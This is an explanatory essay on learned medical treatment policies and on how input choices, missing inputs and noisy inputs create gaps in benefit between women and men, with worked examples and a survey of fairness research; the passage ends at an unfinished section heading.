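# How the inputs of a learned treatment policy can make it serve women and men unequally, and how to detect it

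## Treatment policies learned from patient data

A treatment policy is a rule that takes what a clinic knows about a patient and returns a treatment. Committees of doctors have long written such rules into clinical guidelines. For a learned treatment policy, a computer instead fits the rule to records of who earlier patients were, what treatment they received and how they fared. The facts the rule may use are its inputs, or features, and together they form its input set. People choose the input set, and their choices affect how well the policy works and can make it benefit women and men unequally, even when nobody intended a difference.

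Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic back pain, a talking treatment that teaches people to manage pain, usually takes ten weekly sessions of about an hour, and therapists are scarce. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial among US veterans in which a program would choose how much of a therapist's time each patient got each week. The program could choose an automated call with a recorded message, a 15-minute telephone session, or a long session (an hour in the plan, 45 minutes in the trial itself). Patients would report their progress every day by automated telephone call. Those who were doing well could move to options that took less therapist time, and those who were not could move back up. The case for varying the amount of therapy is fairly strong, since as many as a quarter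 of psychotherapy patients improve after one or two sessions.

### Inputs, treatments and rewards

X denotes a patient's inputs, A the treatment the patient received, and Y the reward, a number that scores how well the treatment turned out. The policy's designers choose how to define the reward. In the pain trial, it combined the change in steps walked with patients' answers about how much pain interfered with their lives, minus a small penalty for therapist time. A policy trained on this reward could therefore choose a treatment with a slightly worse result for the patient if it saved enough therapist time.

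Every patient also has a set of potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the reward that would follow if the patient received treatment a. Each week, a pain patient has three: one for the recorded call, one for the short session and one for the long session. The records contain only the outcome of the treatment actually given, so nobody can check a recommendation patient by patient. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this difficulty, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Any comparison has to be made across patients, and patients who received different treatments usually differed in other ways too.

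A policy, written π, is then a function: π(x) is the treatment it recommends to a patient with inputs x. Its policy value is

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))],

where E stands for the average over patients. In words: give every patient the treatment that the rule picks, and take the average reward. Gutman and colleagues, who work on patients in hospital with heart failure and kidney injury, think it hopeless to get the effect right for each and every patient. They also think it unnecessary. A recommendation system is worth having, on their account, if following it would give better average outcomes than current practice.

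Suppose a pain clinic has two kinds of patient. The following invented numbers are the average reward for each kind under each option.

| Patients | Share of clinic | Recorded call | Short session | Long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met their step goal on most days | 60% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Missed it on most days | 40% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

If everyone must get the same treatment, the short session is best, with a value of 0.446, although it is not the best option for either kind of patient. A policy that gives the recorded call to the first kind and the long session to the second has a value of 0.468.

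The gain exists only because the two kinds of patient do best on different treatments. Li and Brunskill (2026) point out in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* that it is not enough for a treatment to help some people more than others. They revisited a trial in which patients with chronic depression received a drug, psychotherapy or both. Earlier researchers had used 50 characteristics of 647 of those patients to learn an individualised policy, which recommended the combination for everybody. Using their own test, Li and Brunskill also found no significant benefit from personalising.

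### How a computer learns the rule

There are two main ways to learn a policy. The indirect way is to estimate what each treatment does for each kind of patient and then recommend the one that looks best. With only two treatments, this means estimating the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average difference between Y(1) and Y(0) among patients with inputs x. The policy treats when the estimate is positive. Gutman and colleagues describe the two simplest methods. The first fits a single model of the reward with the treatment as one of the inputs, but the model may give the treatment too little weight and shrink its estimated effect towards zero. The second fits a separate model for each treatment, which is more flexible but noisier, particularly when far fewer patients had one treatment than the other.

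The direct route estimates the value of each candidate rule from the records and keeps the one that scores highest, without first estimating treatment effects. In the invented clinic there are only nine possible rules (three options for each of two kinds of patient), so a computer could try them all. Real input sets allow far too many rules to try. Several of the direct methods listed in *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) therefore treat the search as a classification task, in which the computer learns to sort patients into those who should have the treatment and those who should not.

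Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, have the designer fix the permitted class of rules in advance, for instance small decision trees. They then bound the regret, which is the gap in value between the learned rule and the best rule in the class. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of patients and grows with the complexity of the class, so a simple class needs less data. Learning a rule directly can find a nearly best rule without an accurate model of every treatment effect, but it is opaque. Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, prefer to keep the effect estimates in medicine, because clinicians can compare an estimated effect with what they know and weigh it against side effects.

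Both approaches start from a fixed set of records, whereas a contextual bandit learns while treating patients. For each decision, the algorithm reads the patient's inputs, picks one treatment, receives the reward for that treatment only, and updates its estimates before the next decision. Because it gets no data on what the other treatments would have done, it sometimes has to try options that currently look second best, which researchers call exploration. Athey and Wager consider the problem harder than learning from records for this reason, but easier because the experimenter controls which treatment each patient gets at every step.

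*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) reports that contextual bandits are the most common algorithms that learn as they go in trials of digital health tools. It describes one that decides when to send app notifications about salt to people with high blood pressure. The pain program uses the same type of algorithm. Piette and colleagues designed it to learn from each patient's own responses and those of similar patients, and which patients count as similar depends on the inputs.

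### Where designers choose the inputs

Designers of a treatment policy first choose which data to collect. For the pain program, these included steps, pain intensity, sleep, practice of the skills taught in therapy and how far pain interfered with daily life. The weekly decision could depend only on what patients reported by telephone. Gutman and colleagues stress that inputs must also be available before the decision is made, which rules out much of what ends up in a medical record.

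The patients' answers must then be coded as numbers. *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done for the pain data. Patients reported their step count each day, and the input was the proportion of days in the week on which they walked 10% more than their average in the most recent earlier week with data. Someone who walks 2,000 steps a day and someone who walks 9,000 can therefore have the same value for this input. Sleep quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, was averaged over the days on which the patient answered and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the input doesn't show whether the patient answered twice or seven times.

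Designers also leave out information they have. An input may cost too much to collect from every patient, or patients may not want to share it. Athey and Wager mention emergency staff who need a rule simple enough to apply in the field, and fairness rules that limit a policy to certain characteristics even though others are on record. Analysts can also use information in their estimates without making it an input to the policy. In Li and Brunskill's example, a cancer patient's address may help to predict future health and so improve the estimates, but the choice of treatment depends on the size of the tumour, not the address.

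In the invented clinic, suppose the designers drop the step goal from the policy's inputs so that patients have one less question to answer. The policy can no longer distinguish patients who met their goal from those who missed it, so it gives everyone the short session. Compared with the better policy, patients who met their goal lose 0.01 each and those who missed it lose 0.04.

Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, measured how much the choice of inputs can matter. They used data from three trials of remote monitoring in 281 young people with type 1 diabetes. Each patient wore a sensor that measured their glucose every five minutes, and clinicians reviewed the readings and sent some patients advice, such as a change of insulin dose. The reward was the week-to-week change in the share of readings between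 70 and 180 mg/dL, called time in range. The policy had to choose which patients to message and what kind of message to send when the clinic could reach only a quarter of its patients.

Two weeks of readings contain 4,032 numbers per patient, and the training data covered 91 patients. Ferstad and colleagues compared five ways of condensing the readings. Two compressed the raw readings automatically, and three started from summaries that clinicians already use: a list of nearly fifty items that included sex and age, a subset selected by an algorithm, and the 13 items on the clinicians' own dashboard, which included neither sex nor age. Policies built on most of the automatic compressions did no better than messaging patients at random. Among the clinical lists, the shortest did best. The best policy using that list improved time in range by an average of 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence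 interval 5.6 to 7.6) among the patients it selected, when tested on patients whose data were not used in training.

The inputs don't account for all of that difference, because the winning policy also grouped the messages by clinical content, which helped. The estimate also depends on a correction, because clinicians tend to write to patients whose control has just slipped, and many of them would have recovered anyway. Ferstad and colleagues could adjust only for what was on record. Still, the comparison suggests that more information doesn't always make a policy better. With a few hundred patients, extra inputs can make the useful ones harder to identify. The 6.6 points are also an average over all the selected patients, both girls and boys.

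### Predicting well and choosing well

An input's value to a treatment policy depends on how much it improves the policy's choices, not its predictions, because a prediction error matters only when it changes a choice. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, imagine a firm that sends an offer to any customer whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1% as a result. If the model estimates a 10% increase for a customer when the true increase is 5%, the error is large, but the customer gets the offer either way.

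In the clinic, too, a model with less accurate predictions can recommend the better treatment. Patients who missed their step goal have true average rewards of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.42 under the three options. A model that predicts 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 is off by at least 0.15 on every option, but it correctly recommends the long session. A second model predicts 0.30, 0.41 and 0.40, which is never off by more than 0.03, but it recommends the short session and so lowers these patients' average reward by 0.04.

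The problem extends beyond small examples. Frauen and colleagues proved that, for any neural network of fixed design, some pattern of treatment effects exists where the network's most accurate approximation leads to worse decisions than the same network would make with other parameter values. Their example fits a straight line to a curved treatment effect. The best-fitting line crosses zero at a different point from the curve, and everyone between the two points gets the wrong treatment. A model flexible enough to capture the true effect avoids this problem, but designers often deliberately restrict models to keep them easy to interpret or to stop them from fitting noise.

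One input can make a model's predictions much more accurate without changing any recommendation, while another can change many recommendations but barely improve the predictions. A model that predicts equally well for women and men may also serve one group worse, because that group's prediction errors may occur close to the point where the recommended treatment changes, while the other group's occur far from it.

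### An average over everyone

Training looks for the policy with the highest value averaged over all patients, so each group counts in proportion to its size. In the clinic example without the step-goal question, if patients who miss their goal make up 10% of the total instead of 40%, the best single treatment becomes the recorded call, with an average of 0.480 against 0.479 for the short session. Compared with the short session, the call is better by 0.01 for each patient in the majority and worse by 0.08 for each patient in the minority. Training that works correctly will still choose the call, even though the minority do 0.12 worse with it than with the long session, which suits them best.

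Restoring the question removes the conflict, because each kind of patient then gets the treatment that works best for them, whatever their share of the clinic's patients. A small group's losses have little effect on which policy is chosen when the inputs don't distinguish the group from the majority, when the permitted rules are too simple to treat it differently, or when the records include too few of its members to show what works for them.

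*FairITR* (2026) compared several methods for learning treatment rules and found that, on real data, methods that ignored fairness often achieved good average values but with substantial disparities between groups. On one dataset, the method with the highest value had a disparity score close to 0.5, while methods that built fairness into the training generally had much lower disparity scores. However, this score measures disparity in treatment decisions, and two groups can receive the same mix of treatments but benefit from them by very different amounts.

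## Three ways to measure a gap in benefit between women and men

To compare how much a policy benefits women and men, an analyst first computes its value for each group separately. For women this is

V(π | women) = E[Y(π(X)) | women],

which is the policy value averaged over women only. V(π | men) is the same average for men. The value gap is the plain difference between them:

value gap = V(π | women) − V(π | men).

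This leaves out where each group started. The gain gap compares the groups' improvements over usual care, meaning whatever clinicians did before the policy arrived:

gain gap = [V(π | women) − V(usual care | women)] − [V(π | men) − V(usual care | men)].

The shortfall gap compares how much each group loses by not having the best policy. Best(women) stands for the highest value for women that any permitted rule could reach with a stated reference set of inputs, and Best(men) for the same thing for men:

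shortfall gap = [Best(women) − V(π | women)] − [Best(men) − V(π | men)].

An invented example shows how far the three can disagree.

| | Usual care | Policy | Best attainable | Gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The value gap is −0.13, so men do better under the policy. The gain gap is +0.07, so women have gained more from it. The shortfall gap is also +0.07, but here a positive number is bad for women, because it measures a loss: women miss 0.08 that they could have had and men miss 0.01. (The two 0.07s are a coincidence.)

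These figures are all correct, and simple arithmetic connects them. The value gap equals the gap under usual care plus the gain gap (−0.13 = −0.20 + 0.07). It also equals the gap between the two best attainable values minus the shortfall gap (−0.13 = −0.06 − 0.07). So the policy narrowed the gap from 0.20 to 0.13. A gap of 0.06 would remain even if each group had the best policy available to it, and the other 0.07 exists because this policy falls further short of that best for women than for men.

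The best rule for women may differ from the best rule for men, and a policy whose inputs do not distinguish the sexes may be unable to follow both. A policy that takes sex as an input can apply each group's best rule to that group. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) use this construction in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* to prove that a single policy can have the highest value both overall and for whichever group does worse.

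### The input effect

The gaps describe one policy. To learn what a particular input does, an analyst trains two policies that differ only in their input sets, A and B, and subtracts:

input effect = gap under the policy trained with B − gap under the policy trained with A.

The training records, the learning method, the reward and the permitted rules all have to stay the same, or the difference will combine the effects of several causes.

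Suppose that half the patients in the invented pain clinic are women, and that 60% of the women but only 20% of the men missed their step goal on most days. The policy that uses the step-goal question gives the long session to patients who missed their goal on most days and the recorded call to the rest. Its value is 0.452 for women and 0.484 for men, a value gap of −0.032. Without the question, everyone gets the short session, and the values drop to 0.424 and 0.468, a gap of −0.044. The input effect of dropping the question is therefore −0.012, because women lose 0.028 on average and men lose 0.016.

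It doesn't matter much which gap the analyst uses for this, because usual care and the best attainable values are the same before and after the change and cancel in the subtraction. The input effect on the gain gap is also −0.012. On the shortfall gap it is +0.012, because shortfalls count losses. People who disagree about which gap is the right measure of fairness can therefore still agree on an input's effect.

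### An earlier version of the shortfall

In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) used two measures similar to the shortfall gap. One is regret, measured against the optimal policy. The other is the accuracy gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the policy picks the best treatment for each person.

Their data came from a US programme of child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right treatment for every child, and they compared children of white and non-white mothers. They hid birth weight from all the models, then also removed the one or two inputs most closely correlated with it. With only birth weight hidden, their best model had a regret (average loss) of 0.19 and an accuracy gap of 0.030. Removing head size as well nearly doubled the regret to 0.35 but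 hardly changed the accuracy gap, which was 0.027. When they also removed weeks born early, the regret rose to 0.55 and the accuracy gap to 0.047.

Regret measures the size of the loss, but Madras and colleagues report it only for the groups combined. They report accuracy for each group, but accuracy counts small and large mistakes equally. In the pain clinic without the step-goal question, the short session is the wrong choice for every patient, so accuracy is zero for both women and men. The accuracy gap is therefore zero, although women lose nearly twice as much as men. The shortfall gap is the difference between the two groups' regret, computed against a stated set of inputs.

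### What a patient, a hospital and a regulator need to know

A woman deciding whether to follow the policy's advice would want to know women's gain. In the first example it is 0.12, which means that women do better on average with the policy than without it. Women's shortfall of 0.08 might also interest her, because it gives her a reason to ask whether the clinic has overlooked something about patients like her. The three gaps are of little use to her, since they all compare women with men.

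A hospital that is about to replace usual care has more reason to look at the gain gap. Gultchin, Guo and colleagues propose a closely related requirement, equal benefit, in *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023). In one of their examples, developers are updating a health app. Younger users will probably benefit more from the update whatever the developers do, and the developers may only want to avoid making an existing difference in health worse. Equal benefit is stricter than a gain gap of zero because it requires the whole distribution of individual improvements to match across groups. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a change (the fundamental problem of causal inference), so they can only put bounds on that distribution. The gain gap avoids this problem because it requires only average gains.

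Equal gains also preserve any earlier inequality, as acknowledged by Gultchin and colleagues, who reserve the requirement for cases where the earlier difference is legitimate or the available actions can't do much about it. In the example, a hospital that looked only at the gain gap would judge the result for women satisfactory and miss that they could have gained another 0.08.

For a regulator, the cause of a difference matters as well as its size. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the US doctrine of disparate impact, which applies chiefly to employment and housing. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that promoted only people with a high-school diploma, a rule that excluded many Black employees. The court held the rule illegal, whatever the employer had intended, because the diploma had little to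 do with doing the job well. The same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work. A medical regulator reasoning this way would treat the value gap as grounds for an inquiry and the shortfall gap as evidence about whether something better was available. A health authority tasked with narrowing differences in health between women and men would care about the value gap for its own sake.

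### Does unequal value prove unfairness?

It is tempting to go straight from a value gap to a charge of unfairness. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Under the policy, women's average reward is lower than men's.
2. If the policy served both groups equally well, their average rewards would be equal.
3. So the policy serves women less well than men.
4. A policy that serves women less well than men without a good reason is unfair.
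5. There is no good reason in this case.
6. So the policy is unfair.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, and few people would dispute premise 4. Premise 2 is the problem, because a policy can give every patient the best available treatment and still produce unequal averages if the groups differ in how ill they are or how well they respond.

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives an invented example. Cancer patients have a severity score between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3 among men and 1/3 among women. Surgery raises a patient's chance of being alive after two years by a third of the score, for men and women alike. In the paper's equations, surgery never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, so if the hospital can operate on everyone, doing so is best for each patient. The equations imply that about 59% of men and 54% of women then survive,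 and that surgery adds 22 percentage points to men's survival and 11 to women's. The value gap and the gain gap both favour men, but the shortfall gap is zero because no patient could have been treated better.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that a model can predict outcomes as well as its inputs allow, with unlimited and representative data, and still perform better on average for one group than another. This can happen under each of the group differences they examine, such as different mixes of patients or a different relation between the inputs and the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this infra-marginality. Both papers are mainly about predictions and error rates, but the reasoning also applies to policy value, because it too is an average over the patients in a group.

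Pfohl and colleagues suggest a more careful comparison, in which the analyst reweights the patients so that the groups match on some characteristic. In the surgery example, women and men with the same severity survive equally often, so the gap disappears once the analyst reweights the men to match the women's mix of severities. The gap would remain if surgery worked differently in equally ill women and men. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a bad model can pass this test. If the hospital operated only on patients in the milder half of the severity scale, the policy would be terrible for both women and men, but those with the same severity would still fare equally.

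Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of fairness depend on what they know about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate cancer-detection systems for patients of two races. Respondents preferred a system with equal accuracy when models trained on each race separately did equally well, or when the survey included no figures for those models. When one model did better than the other, respondents often thought it fairer for the final system to keep that difference. The paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about whether a shortage of data on one race made people more or less tolerant of a difference. The study is weak evidence of what patients think about unequal benefit, because the researchers asked about accuracy and recruited through engineering mailing lists, student residences and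 data-science groups.

### The inputs were a choice

The objection defeats premise 2 as stated, but it assumes that a policy is "best for every individual", which nobody can establish outside an invented example. A real policy can at most be best for patients who share the same recorded inputs, and people choose which inputs to record. Pfohl and colleagues themselves define the best model relative to the inputs it has. A model that is best without knowing a patient's group may not be best for each group.

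Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that estimates an applicant's risk of default from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the estimates are correct on average for both groups. The bank can still use them to refuse loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can cause the same harm unintentionally by leaving out important predictors.

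Similarly, if the pain clinic doesn't ask the step-goal question, giving everyone the short session is the best policy for the clinic as a whole. Defending the policy on those grounds would not address a patient's complaint that the clinic stopped asking the question.

Under this reply, not every gap is an injustice. In the surgery example, the gap remains however much the hospital measures, because every patient already has the best treatment. People can still dispute what belongs in the reference set. Including a scan that no clinic can afford could make any policy look bad. Comparing the pain policy only with other rules that don't use the step goal would make it look better, cutting women's shortfall from 0.028 to 0.012 and men's from 0.016 to zero without changing anyone's care. It seems reasonable to include what the clinic could obtain before the decision at an acceptable cost, but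 people will disagree about what cost is acceptable.

Plecko and Bareinboim point out that the benefit of a treatment may itself reflect discrimination. For example, women might respond less well to surgery because their doctors refer them later. The late referrals would then lower Best(women), and a policy with no shortfall gap would not correct this. They propose splitting the difference in benefit by the causal routes that produce it and letting the decision-maker judge which routes are discriminatory.

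Premise 2 would be more plausible if it were about shortfalls, because a policy that served both groups equally well would leave them equally close to the best they could have had. The argument would then need a defence of the reference set and some reason to think that the best attainable values do not themselves result from unfair treatment, and a value gap alone provides neither.

### Equal treatment and equal benefit

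Frauen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fairness in treatment policies. Action fairness requires the recommendation to be statistically independent of sex, so that women and men receive each treatment at the same rate. Value fairness concerns how much each group benefits. One version requires the value gap between the groups to stay below a chosen limit, and another requires the policy to make the worse-off group's value as high as possible.

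They use an invented example about student loans, where the reward is the expected change in salary. Half of the women and half of the men have high grades.

| Students | Reward with a loan | Reward without a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 0 | 1 |
| Women, high grades | −1 | 1 |
| Men, low grades | 0 | 1 |
| Men, high grades | 1 | 0 |

A policy that lends to everyone with high grades gives loans to half the women and half the men, but the average reward is 0 for women and 1 for men. A policy that lends only to men with high grades gives loans to half the men and no women, yet the average reward is 1 for both. Equal treatment rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal benefit.

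Requiring both can hurt both groups. The best policy that meets both requirements lends to a randomly chosen third of the students with high grades. Women and men then average 0.67 each, and both groups are worse off than under the policy that lends only to men.

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) discuss when each kind of fairness fits in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. Suppose unemployed women gain more from vocational training and unemployed men from computer courses. Assigning all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses gives the best employment results, but an employment office that wants both programmes open to everyone may find this unacceptable. Bearth and colleagues point out that the law often requires equal treatment, and they cite the Swiss constitution. Action fairness makes most sense where people value access to the treatment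 in itself. This is less often the case in medicine, since a patient who doesn't need an operation loses nothing by not having it.

For scarce treatments, Plecko and Bareinboim suggest a criterion called benefit fairness, which requires that patients who stand to gain the same amount have the same chance of treatment, whatever their sex. If the hospital in their example can operate on only half its patients, the best policy is to choose those with a severity above 0.5. This policy satisfies benefit fairness, but 75% of men and 25% of women have surgery, and the average gain in survival, counting patients who don't have surgery, is 19 percentage points for men and 6 for women. Scarcity also complicates the shortfall gap, because the best attainable result for women depends on how many of the operations they could have.

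### Counterfactual fairness

The criteria so far compare groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask instead whether one person would have had the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. For a treatment policy, let D(s) be the recommendation that a patient would receive if their sex were s. The policy is counterfactually fair if

P(D(s) = a | X = x, sex = s) = P(D(s′) = a | X = x, sex = s)

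for every treatment a, every set of inputs x and every pair of sexes s and s′. Both sides concern the same patient, with her actual inputs and her actual sex. Only the imagined sex changes.

Checking whether a policy is counterfactually fair requires a causal model of how sex affects the inputs. For a woman who rates her pain at 6, the analyst first uses her data to infer the background factors that sex does not influence, such as the extent of an injury. The analyst then changes her sex in the model, keeps those factors fixed, and works out what rating she would have given and what the policy would then have recommended. If the model implies that she would have answered 5 as a man, and the policy offers the long session only for ratings of 6 or higher, the policy is not counterfactually fair.

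That policy never used her sex as an input. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that policies that make repeated decisions can also treat groups unequally without using group membership as an input. In its example, a trial's algorithm chose each week between two kinds of automated call and a live call from a counsellor. Such an algorithm can withhold the counsellor from one group because the patients' answers partly reveal which group they belong to.

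The result also depends on the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the criterion is much the same as requiring equal treatment rates, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this.

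Kusner and colleagues state that their definition does not depend on how good the predictions are. Applied to a treatment policy, it also does not depend on how much patients benefit. If the pain clinic gave everyone the recorded call, the policy would be counterfactually fair, because each patient would get the same treatment whatever their sex, and treatment rates would be equal. But women's average reward would be 0.38 and men's 0.46, a value gap two and a half times as large as under the policy that uses the step goal.

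## How a missing or noisy input creates a gap

Suppose a clinic offers a treatment that helps only patients with a certain symptom. Treating a patient who has the symptom gives a reward of +2, and treating one who doesn't gives −1 because of side effects. Leaving a patient untreated gives 0. In this example, 60% of the men and 20% of the women have the symptom, and women make up 12.5% of the patients.

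If the symptom is one of the policy's inputs, training produces a policy that treats the patients who have it. The average value is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for men and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for women. No patient could have had a better treatment, so neither group has a shortfall. Women's average is lower only because fewer of them have the symptom that the treatment can help.

Without the symptom as an input, the policy cannot tell patients apart and must treat everybody or nobody. Treating everybody gives men an average outcome of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 and women 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. The average over all patients is 0.875 × 0.8 − 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is better than the 0 from treating nobody, so the policy treats everybody. Dropping the symptom lowers the average outcome by 0.4 for men and 0.8 for women, and leaves women worse off than with no treatment.

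If the designers put sex in the symptom's place, the policy treats all the men and none of the women.

| Inputs | Men | Women | All patients | Value gap | Shortfall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.10 | −0.8 | 0 |
| None | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.65 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Sex | 0.8 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.8 | 0 |

The shortfalls here use the symptom as the reference set. If usual care is no treatment, the gain gap equals the value gap. The policies in the first and last rows have identical gaps, but both groups are 0.4 worse off under the last. Gaps can't show a loss that is the same for women and men, so an analyst also needs each group's value.

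Women lose twice as much as men from the missing symptom because treating everybody is a mistake for 80% of women and 40% of men. With two options, a group's shortfall is the share of its patients who get the wrong one, multiplied by their average loss from that mistake.

### Whose average decides

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025), in *Leave No One Undermined*, state the general rule that a policy maximising the average reward treats either all or none of the patients who share the same inputs, depending on whether their average benefit is positive. How widely the benefit varies among them does not affect the decision.

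In the symptom example, treating everybody gives men an average gain of 0.8 and women an average loss of 0.4. If women make up a share w of the patients, the average benefit is 0.8 − 1.2w, which is positive as long as women are less than two-thirds of the clinic. The policy would therefore still harm women in a clinic with equal numbers of each sex. Training weights a group by both its size and how much its members stand to gain or lose.

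Once women make up more than two-thirds of patients, the policy treats nobody. Both groups then average 0, so the value gap disappears, but men fall 1.2 short of what they could have had and women fall 0.4 short. The shortfall gap is −0.8, so men now lose more than women from the missing input.

Kitagawa and colleagues give an example using real treatment effects from a randomised trial of a mentoring programme for disadvantaged teenagers in Germany. In the trial, mentoring improved job prospects for teenagers from the poorest backgrounds and worsened them for the others, possibly because it displaced more useful support from their families. If officials cannot measure family background, or may not use it as an input, the policy with the highest average outcome is to mentor everyone. This gives the poorest teenagers their best result but leaves the others 0.22 below theirs on an index of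 job prospects.

The average loss is 0.12, which implies that slightly more than half of the teenagers lose. This majority still gets the wrong treatment because each of the poorest teenagers gains about three times as much as each of the others loses. The officials are imaginary, and the calculation assumes the trial's estimates are exact.

### An unreliable answer

An input can also become less reliable while the policy still uses it. Suppose the clinic asks about the symptom, but some answers are wrong. The error rate is the same for women and men, and for patients with and without the symptom.

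| Wrong answers | Best rule without sex as an input | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Treat those who answer yes | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 20% | Treat those who answer yes | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 29% | Treat those who answer yes | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 30% | Treat everybody | 0.80 | −0.40 |

At first the errors harm men more, because more men have the symptom, and missing it loses 2 points while treating someone needlessly loses 1. Just above 29%, so many of the patients who answer no have the symptom that the policy does best on average by ignoring the answer. Men then do slightly better than before, while women lose almost half a point. A small change in the quality of an input can therefore affect women very strongly or hardly at all, depending on whether it changes the policy's rule.

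Adding sex as an input would not help if every answer were right, but at a 30% error rate it would, because the policy could treat all the men and only the women who answered yes. Women would average 0.04 under that policy.

### Equal noise and unequal errors

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that this kind of noise, which is the same in both groups, also makes predictions worse for one group than the other. This happens even with unlimited data, correct outcomes, and the same relation between features and outcome in both groups.

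Each person has true features z, which determine the outcome exactly:

y = βᵀz + α.

Here β is the list of weights on the features, α is a constant, and the superscript T means that we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. The computer receives x = z + u instead of z, where u is random noise that averages zero and is independent of the person's group and features. It then fits a straight line from x to y by the standard method of least squares, which minimises the average squared error.

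The result depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between people:

Λ = (Σ_z + Σ_u)⁻¹ Σ_u.

Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the true features, which records how they vary individually and together, and Σ_u is the same for the noise. With a single feature, Λ is the noise's share of the total variance in the recorded input. The fitted weights are (I − Λ)β, where I is the identity matrix, so with one feature the slope shrinks by the fraction Λ. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. It pulls every prediction towards the average for the whole population, which is a reasonable response to an unreliable input but works better for some groups than for others.

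Write Δμ for the difference between the two groups' average true features. The difference between their average errors is then

|(Λβ)ᵀΔμ|.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with one feature and an outcome equal to it (y = z). The first group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the second has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The first group is twice as large as the second. (The paper's text at one point has the sizes the other way round, but its results follow only from these.)

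The variance of z within the groups averages 2/3, and the distance between the group means adds 2, for a total of 8/3. The noise's share is therefore 1/(8/3 + 1) = 3/11, and the fitted slope is 8/11 instead of 1. The overall mean of z is 2, so the intercept is 3/11 × 2 = 6/11. For the first group, the average prediction is 8/11 + 6/11 = 14/11, which is too high by 3/11. For the second group, it is 38/11, which is too low by 6/11. The gap is therefore 9/11, which matches the formula's result of 3/11 × 3.

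The smaller group's error is twice as large because the overall average lies closer to the larger group's average. In general, each group's average error equals the gap between the two groups' averages multiplied by the *other* group's share of the population. This is another case of majority weighting, and more data would not reduce the error.

Four factors determine how unequal the errors are. More noise increases Λ and flattens the line further. The difference in means drives the gap in average error. Differences in variance and in group size matter when the analyst looks at squared errors, where the gap is

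|(Λβ)ᵀΔΣ(Λβ) − (p₁ − p₀)((Λβ)ᵀΔμ)²|,

with ΔΣ the difference between the groups' variances and p₁ and p₀ their shares of the population. In the example, the average squared error is 0.64 in the larger group and 0.90 in the smaller one. Most of that difference comes from the second term, which would be zero if the groups were the same size.

If the model is also given each person's group, the slope in the example falls to 2/5, and membership of the second group adds 9/5 to a prediction. The average error becomes zero in both groups, and squared errors fall in both. However, two people from different groups with the same true z now get predictions that differ by 9/5 on average. Khani and Liang also show that if the two groups later become alike, a model without group membership stops treating them unequally at once. In a model that uses group membership, the old difference shrinks gradually,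 roughly in proportion to the old records' share of the data. With twice as many new records as old ones, about a third of the difference remains.

They tested the theory by adding noise to real data and by removing features, which is equivalent to adding infinite noise. Among 20,798 law students, women and men had almost the same average final grades and similar features, and the added noise created no gap between them. Among 649 secondary-school students, girls' and boys' average grades differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the model did not know these students' sex, the gap between its average errors for girls and boys widened as the noise grew. An unreliable or missing input is therefore most likely to create a gap when women and men differ in what it measures.

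### From wrong predictions to wrong treatments

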